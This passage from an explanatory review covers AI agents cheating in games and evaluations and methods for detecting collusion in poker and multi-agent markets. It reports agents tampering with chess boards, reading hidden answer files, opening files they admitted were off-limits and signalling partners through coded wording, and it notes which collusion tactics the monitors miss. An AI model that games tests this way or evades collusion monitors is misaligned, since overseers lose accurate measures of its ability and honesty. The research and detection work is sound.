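Several models therefore cheated often even when an honest win was possible. Honest play in these games did not predict honesty elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but always cheated in a writing test, for example by reading another candidate's work. Cheating rates also depend on the software that connects the model to the game. When Phan and colleagues replaced each developer's own software with a general-purpose alternative, GPT-6 Astra's rate in the board games rose from 25% to 57.5%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%.

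### Did the agents break a rule?

One view is that an agent told only to win, and given access to the game's files, breaks no stated rule by changing them. o1-preview made this argument while losing one of Palisade's chess games. It wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then changed the board position.

This argument has some merit. People routinely ask AI agents to get a result on a computer without listing the permitted methods, and expect them to look through files and work around obstacles. If a task is impossible by ordinary means, an agent might reasonably conclude that the user wants to see whether it can find another way. And if the experimenter wanted only chess moves, they could have given the agent a tool that accepted nothing else.

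The opposing view is that "win" already has a meaning in chess, and nobody needs a written rule to know that a player who rearranges the pieces while the opponent is looking away has not won. Phan and colleagues make a similar point about job interviews, where an interviewer who wants to see a candidate's own work doesn't have to list every forbidden kind of help. The reasoning of o1-preview can also count against it, because distinguishing winning from winning fairly suggests that it did not mistake tampering for a fair win.

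The two sides are partly answering different questions. The opposing view is clearly right about whether the agent won at chess, because that depends on the rules of chess, much as the UK Supreme Court judged Phil Ivey's conduct by the game and not by his beliefs. But whether the agent disobeyed its user depends on what it had reason to think the user wanted, and a prompt that demands an impossible win is poor evidence of that. An agent could therefore fail to win at chess while sincerely trying to do what it was asked.

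### Experiments that could decide

If agents tamper because they have misunderstood the task, a clear prohibition should stop nearly all of it. Roth and colleagues compared prompts that only set the goal of winning, prompts that also told agents to follow the rules, and prompts that explicitly forbade hacking. Across five models and three puzzles, each stricter prompt reduced hacking, but none eliminated it.

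When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never cheated at chess, but Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 20% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%. Astra may have cheated earlier because it misunderstood what was allowed, but that is a poor explanation for Gemini's cheating.

Even this test leaves some doubt, because "Don't cheat!" is unclear about whether using the engine is cheating. A better prompt would name the forbidden act, for instance by telling the agent to choose its own moves without an engine. Phan and colleagues object that explicit bans test whether a model follows instructions, and may also reveal that someone is checking. Across their benchmark, however, suspicion did not seem to make agents more honest. They cheated in 75% of runs where they voiced suspicion that the test was about honesty, compared with 62% of the others.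 Suspicion could still have had an effect, since the agents that found the bait had more reason to be suspicious.

Another test is to ask the agent afterwards whether its act was allowed, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models said less than half the time that their own cheating was wrong. A denial is hard to interpret because the model may sincerely believe the act was allowed or may be hiding what it did.

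Asking a second copy of the model, which hasn't played and has no actions to defend, would help show whether the player knew the rules. If the copy reads the prompt and says that editing the board is forbidden, the player probably knew that too. But a model can know a rule and still break it. In a protein-design test, Phan and colleagues recorded Claude Opus 5 writing that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opening them in its next action.

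Roth and colleagues found that in runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had read the hidden answer once almost always did so again. They take this as a sign of deliberate exploitation. The repetition makes an accident unlikely, but it does not show that the model knew it was cheating, because a model that believed the answer file was a permitted resource would also keep using it.

Roth and colleagues also varied the pressure to win. They told some agents simply to win, others that they would face rewards and punishments, and others that they would be replaced if they lost. The threats had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked slightly less when the stakes were higher. Every version still asked the agent to win, so none removed the pressure completely.

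The difficulty of the game mattered much more. Hacking generally increased when the researchers allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi. A similar test in the chess experiment would give the agent an opponent it can beat and tell it that an honest loss is acceptable. If the agent still changed the board, an impossible task could not be the reason. If it stopped, the original prompt's demand for a win would look like a large part of the cause.

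### How to score a game won by cheating

What counts as cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR (2026), a research organisation, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success.

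METR considers neither figure robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave a third estimate of 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR's definition of cheating also includes exploiting bugs in the test environment, so an evaluator who allowed such exploits would count some of these attempts as successes.

A poker league would face the same choice about how to score tampered hands. Counting them as ordinary wins would reward the agent for tampering. Discarding them would make agents look better than they are if they tamper mostly when they are losing. The win rate that Roth and colleagues report has this problem, because it leaves out games with a hack and models hack more when a game is hard. Counting a tampered game as a loss avoids the problem, but the score then measures honesty as well as skill.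 A league could publish the rate of tampering separately, so that readers can tell a weak player from a strong one that cheats.

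## Finding collusion in the record of play

An agent that opens the file containing the deck order leaves a trace in the computer's logs, but partners who collude through legal bets leave no evidence except the bets. Transcript monitors can't help if the partners exchange no messages, and activation probes can't help if a poker site has no access to the agents' internals. The site does have a record of every move and every card, including cards hidden from the players.

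### Collusion tables

In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (2013), Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling looked for collusion by measuring how much each player's moves change what every other player can expect to win. A list of the biggest winners will not identify colluders, because skilled players also win and unskilled colluders may still lose.

Their method needs a *value function*, which estimates how much each player will win or lose from any point in a hand. They calculate these estimates by assuming that everyone follows a standard poker strategy for the rest of the hand. They then compare the estimates just before and just after each move. Suppose Ben raises, and the estimates go from +2 chips for Ana, −1 for Ben and −1 for Cal to +3, 0 and −3. The raise has helped Ana and Ben by 1 chip each and cost Cal 2.

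A *collusion table* adds up these changes. If Vⱼ is the estimate for player j, then the effect of player k on player j is

C(j, k) = Σ [Vⱼ(after the move) − Vⱼ(before the move)],

where the sum covers all of k's moves. The cards dealt also change the estimates, and those changes go in a separate column. Here is an invented table, in chips per 100 hands:

| Effect on | Ana's moves | Ben's moves | Cal's moves | Luck of the deal | Result |
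|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2 | +6 | −1 | −8 | −5 |
| Ben | +5 | −3 | −1 | −6 | −5 |
| Cal | −3 | −3 | +2 | +14 | +10 |

Each column adds up to zero, because chips only move between players. Each row adds up to that player's result, provided the players take every seat equally often. Ana and Ben both lost money, so their results would not attract attention. But each one's moves helped the other and hurt Cal, whose profit came from good cards.

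Mazrooei and colleagues turn the table into two scores for each pair:

- **Total impact** adds the four entries that show the pair's effect on itself. Ana and Ben score −2 + 6 + 5 − 3 = +6, while Ana and Cal score −4 and Ben and Cal −5.
- **Marginal impact** compares how much each player helps the partner with how much they help the others on average. Ana and Ben score (5 + 3) + (6 + 3) = +17, while the other pairs score −8 and −9.

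The total impact and marginal impact scores can differ for chip dumping. If Ana deliberately loses 20 chips to Ben, their total impact is zero because her loss cancels his gain. Their marginal impact is +20 because she gave Ben 20 chips and Cal nothing.

A collusion table may also help when Ana and Ben separately learn that Cal folds too readily, a case that the definition based on payoffs could not handle. When Cal folds a hand that the standard strategy would have played, the table records the loss as an effect of his own move. Ana and Ben would then win his chips without scoring highly as a pair. If they had agreed to raise together, their raises would lower Cal's expected winnings even if he responded correctly, and the loss would appear in their columns.

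### A test with 14 poker programs

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with identified colluders, so they generated their own. They used a short form of three-player limit hold'em with two rounds of betting and three shared cards. To create colluders, they ran CFR on a modified game in which each colluder's payoff was its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's. The colluders averaged an advantage of 5.3 bb/100 over an ordinary CFR program, about what a strong professional wins.

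The full field had seven types of player, each in a strong and a weak version. Besides the two partners, there was a normal player, one that defended itself when it met the partners, one that always played defensively, and two "accidental colluders". One accidental colluder always played to help the player on its right, and the other the player on its left. They represent poor players whose mistakes happen to benefit a neighbour.

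Every possible trio played a million hands. The strong colluders won 3.7 and 3.6 bb/100, only slightly more than the strong normal player's 3.2, and the weak colluders lost about 1.2. Their collusion scores stood out much more clearly. The table gives the scores in bb/100 from one of the two value functions, first with all the hands and then with 100,000 per trio:

| Pair | Total impact, all hands | Total impact, fewer hands | Marginal impact, all hands | Marginal impact, fewer hands |
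|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 8.9 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 7.3 |
| Weak colluders | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Strong and weak accidental colluders, both helping the right | 3.5 | 3.7 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| Strong accidental colluders, one helping the right and one the left | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Next highest pair | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The same four of the 91 pairs ranked highest whichever score or value function the researchers used. The method found the weak colluders even though they lost money. But two of those four pairs had not agreed to collude, and one of those two outscored the real colluders on marginal impact. This may be because marginal impact ignores what a player loses by helping another, so a player who gives chips away scores highly.

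Sorting the hands by seating order should separate accidental colluders from real partners. An accidental colluder helps anyone who sits in the right place, even a stranger, and stops helping when that person moves, while real partners help each other wherever they sit.

Mazrooei and colleagues describe their method as a screening tool, which helps investigators decide whom to look at first but does not prove that two players colluded. They consider the 100,000-hand test realistic because professionals often play more than 400,000 hands a year online. However, each pair's score averages its results over 12 trios, so even this smaller test used 1.2 million hands per pair, and real partners would rarely play that many hands together.

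### Testing for shared information

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for a statistical link between two players' actions. They measure *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one player's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. For actions x and y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))],

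where p(x, y) is how often the two actions occur together. Suppose two players in Rock Paper Scissors each choose all three moves equally often. If they choose independently, the mutual information is 0 bits. If they always make the same move, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the second player copies the first half the time and otherwise picks at random, it is 0.33 bits. Bonjour and colleagues report that the measure detected varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors, and that an extended version was also effective in poker.

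Poker needs an extended version of the test because players see one another's bets. If Ana raises, Ben will fold more often whether or not they are partners, so honest players' actions also carry information about each other. A test can avoid this problem by checking whether a player's actions depend on cards they should not be able to see. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 7,604,541* describes a patent based on this idea. According to the patent, partners who share cards but never act on the information gain nothing from it, so it is enough to detect the changes in play that sharing causes.

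Suppose Ana holds the Queen in three-player Kuhn poker and faces a bet from Cal, while Ben has yet to respond. If Ana is honest, she calls a third of the time whatever Ben holds. If Ben is secretly showing her his card, she might never call when he has the Jack and call half the time when he has the King or Ace. If these three cards are equally likely, she still calls a third of the time overall, so her calling rate looks normal. Sorting the hands by Ben's card shows that her decisions carry 0.25 bits of information about it, which she should not have.

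This evidence is hard to explain innocently, because even a skilled player can't respond to a card they know nothing about. But the test would miss partners who agree to raise together without sharing their cards.

In blackjack, a casino knows every card it has dealt, so it can calculate the count and compare it with each player's bets. Rose and colleagues forbade their Big Players to explain their bet sizes, but the bets were public and had an average correlation of +0.42 with the count. About 15% of players who ignored the count would reach that figure by luck over eight hands, but only about 0.1% would over 50 hands. Even a clear correlation shows only that a player knew the count, not that they colluded, because a lone card counter would produce the same correlation.

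### Rewording a message

Agents sometimes collude through messages that look innocent. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests for this by changing the wording of a message while keeping its meaning. If the wording carries a code, the change should affect how the intended partner acts, but not how an outsider in the same seat acts.

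The test uses saved prompts, so nobody has to replay the game. Another language model rewords the speaker's message, and the experimenter gives both versions several times to a copy of the partner and to an outsider, which is the same model without the partner's secret instructions or private notes. The change in each listener's behaviour is half the sum of the absolute differences between its action probabilities under the two versions. If rewording makes the partner hold its price 40% of the time instead of 90%, and lower it 60% of the time instead of 10%, the change is 0.5. Denamganaï subtracts the change expected from randomness alone. The score, PoPLi, is the partner's change minus the outsider's.

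He tried this in a simulated market where three sellers and three buyers, all run by DeepSeek v4-flash, traded for ten rounds. In some markets, one seller used a feature of its wording as a code to tell another whether to keep or lower its price. PoPLi was 0.59 with the code alone (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75), 0.48 when the seller also stated an intention that agreed with the code, and 0.53 when the stated intention contradicted it. It was between −0.10 and −0.01 in the three kinds of market without a code. Claude Haiku 5.5 found no collusion in the 50 markets when it read only that seller's messages. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged collusion in nine of the ten markets where nobody colluded.

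The code was easy to find in some respects, because Denamganaï told the partner the code, scripted the speaker's messages, and chose a feature that rewording would destroy. A code based on what a message is about would survive rewording, so the test could miss a blackjack team that signals through its topic of conversation. PoPLi was also near zero when two sellers colluded without needing a code, because they shared a reward. The test would likewise miss poker partners who split their winnings and never speak.

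### What poker sites do

Poker sites look at more than the cards and bets. In Britain, RTS 11 of the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021, last updated October 2025) sets out what they must record and what they may look for, including players who share tables or addresses, chip dumping and unusual statistics. Ontario's regulator, AGCO, requires measures to deter, prevent and detect collusion and cheating, including by suspected bots, and requires sites to tell players that using a bot is cheating.

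Sites can detect bots partly from how they click. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes a project that combined statistics on play with internet addresses, hardware details and the timing of clicks. The results were promising, but the project ended early because nobody could predict how well the finished product would work. Internet addresses and hardware details are less useful in an experiment where all the agents run on one computer, since honest agents would share them too.

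Most figures on how well sites catch cheats come from the sites themselves. According to Card Player, PokerStars, which had 65 employees monitoring the integrity of its games, told Pennsylvania regulators that its own alerts had identified 89.9% of collusion cases and that its systems detected 88.96% of "all bots". But a site can count only the cases it knows about. If it found 100 colluding pairs, 90 of them through alerts, and missed another 1,000, it could still report that alerts had identified 90% of cases, despite catching only 9% of the colluders.

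*What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?* reports that partypoker runs every hand through an in-house collusion tool. The company also anonymises the hand records it gives to players, because some had used them to build detailed profiles of their opponents. This protects weaker players but makes it harder for customers to check for cheating on their own.

Players sometimes catch cheats that a site has missed. In *An Inside Look on How WPT Global and A5 Labs Ensure Game*, the poker site WPT Global concedes that it cannot guarantee there are no bots, but says that people who try to run them will lose money and be caught. Brzozowski (2025), in *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy*, reports that a player identified more than 130 suspected bot accounts on the site over four months. The site eventually banned many of them, which suggests that the player was often right, though the total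 is one player's claim. In 2015, a ring of bots reportedly won $1.5 million at low-stakes tables on PokerStars.

In *show us your stats* (2019), the head of poker at the gambling software company Microgaming at the time welcomed a trend of sites publishing how many bot accounts they had closed and how much money they had refunded. Sites had feared that such figures would only draw attention to their failures. The figures are useful, but a rise in closed accounts could mean better detection or more bots. A regulator could measure detection directly by secretly placing its own colluding accounts on a site and counting how many the site caught.

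### Why most flagged pairs may be innocent

Even an accurate test can accuse mostly innocent players if collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of pairs collude, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of innocent pairs. Out of 10,000 pairs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged pairs, or about 15%, are guilty. The test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half the flagged pairs to be guilty, and about 0.1% for nine in ten. The assumption that 1% of pairs collude may also be far too high for a large site. If one pair in 10,000 colludes, only one in 560 pairs flagged by the original test would be guilty.

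A second, equally accurate test could raise the share of flagged pairs that are guilty from 15% to 77%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. In the experiment by Mazrooei and colleagues, both scores put the same accidental colluders in the top four, so requiring a pair to score highly on both would not have cleared anyone. A different kind of test, such as one for dependence on hidden cards, would add more information.

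False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If friends make up a tenth of all innocent pairs, a 5% false-alarm rate could mean that the test flags half the friends and nobody else. A trial only on strangers would miss this problem. Mohsin and Rahman therefore tested their monitors on honest groups that resembled colluders, such as agents who coordinated in a private channel and groups whose members faced open pressure to make the same choice.

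### Players who look like partners

*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a tournament in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Three low-ranked programs at first seemed to be helping certain others on purpose. Closer inspection showed that the programs that benefited had ordinary routines for correcting mistakes, which happened to trigger exploitable behaviour in the three low-ranked ones. The paper concludes that collusion is essentially undetectable when such simple triggers are common, because a program may set one off while playing sensibly.

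Players can be linked without having agreed to collude. Friends may show many of the signs a site looks for, such as logging on together, choosing the same tables and sharing an address. Players who learned from the same solver may make the same unusual bets. Copies of one model share nearly all their habits, and one copy may read another's moves especially well, as the two copies of o3 did in Liar's Poker.

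Shuffling the records can help remove the effect of shared habits. An analyst could compare Ana's moves with moves Ben made in other hands, after the same public betting and with similar cards. Habits would produce the same similarity in the shuffled hands, so any extra link in the real ones must come from something specific to those hands, such as a glimpse of a card. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) applies this general type of test, called a permutation test, to records of an incident in which agents found and used a communication channel. Shuffling would not expose a standing agreement, such as a promise always to raise after a partner, because that depends only on the public betting.

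Replacing Ben with a stranger can expose a standing agreement between him and Ana. If the two are copies of one model, the stranger should be another copy that has never met her. If she helps the new copy just as much, her help probably comes from the model's habits. If she helps only the original Ben, they probably share something else, such as an instruction or a history of returned favours. Denamganaï proposes similar comparisons for coded messages, with one outsider that receives a summary of the partners' past exchanges and another that is a different company's model. If a partner's advantage disappeared against the first outsider, that would point to shared history. If it grew against the second, that would point to something the copies had in common from training.

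*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes another test, for programs that learn to set prices. In its simulations, retraining a program changed its strategy only if the programs had been colluding, and the new strategy was usually more competitive. The paper also describes a version that needs only one program's records, because a program that is still learning tries different moves and so reveals how it would behave in other situations. The test may be harder to interpret in poker, because a language model that plays badly would also change its strategy after retraining as it learned to play better.
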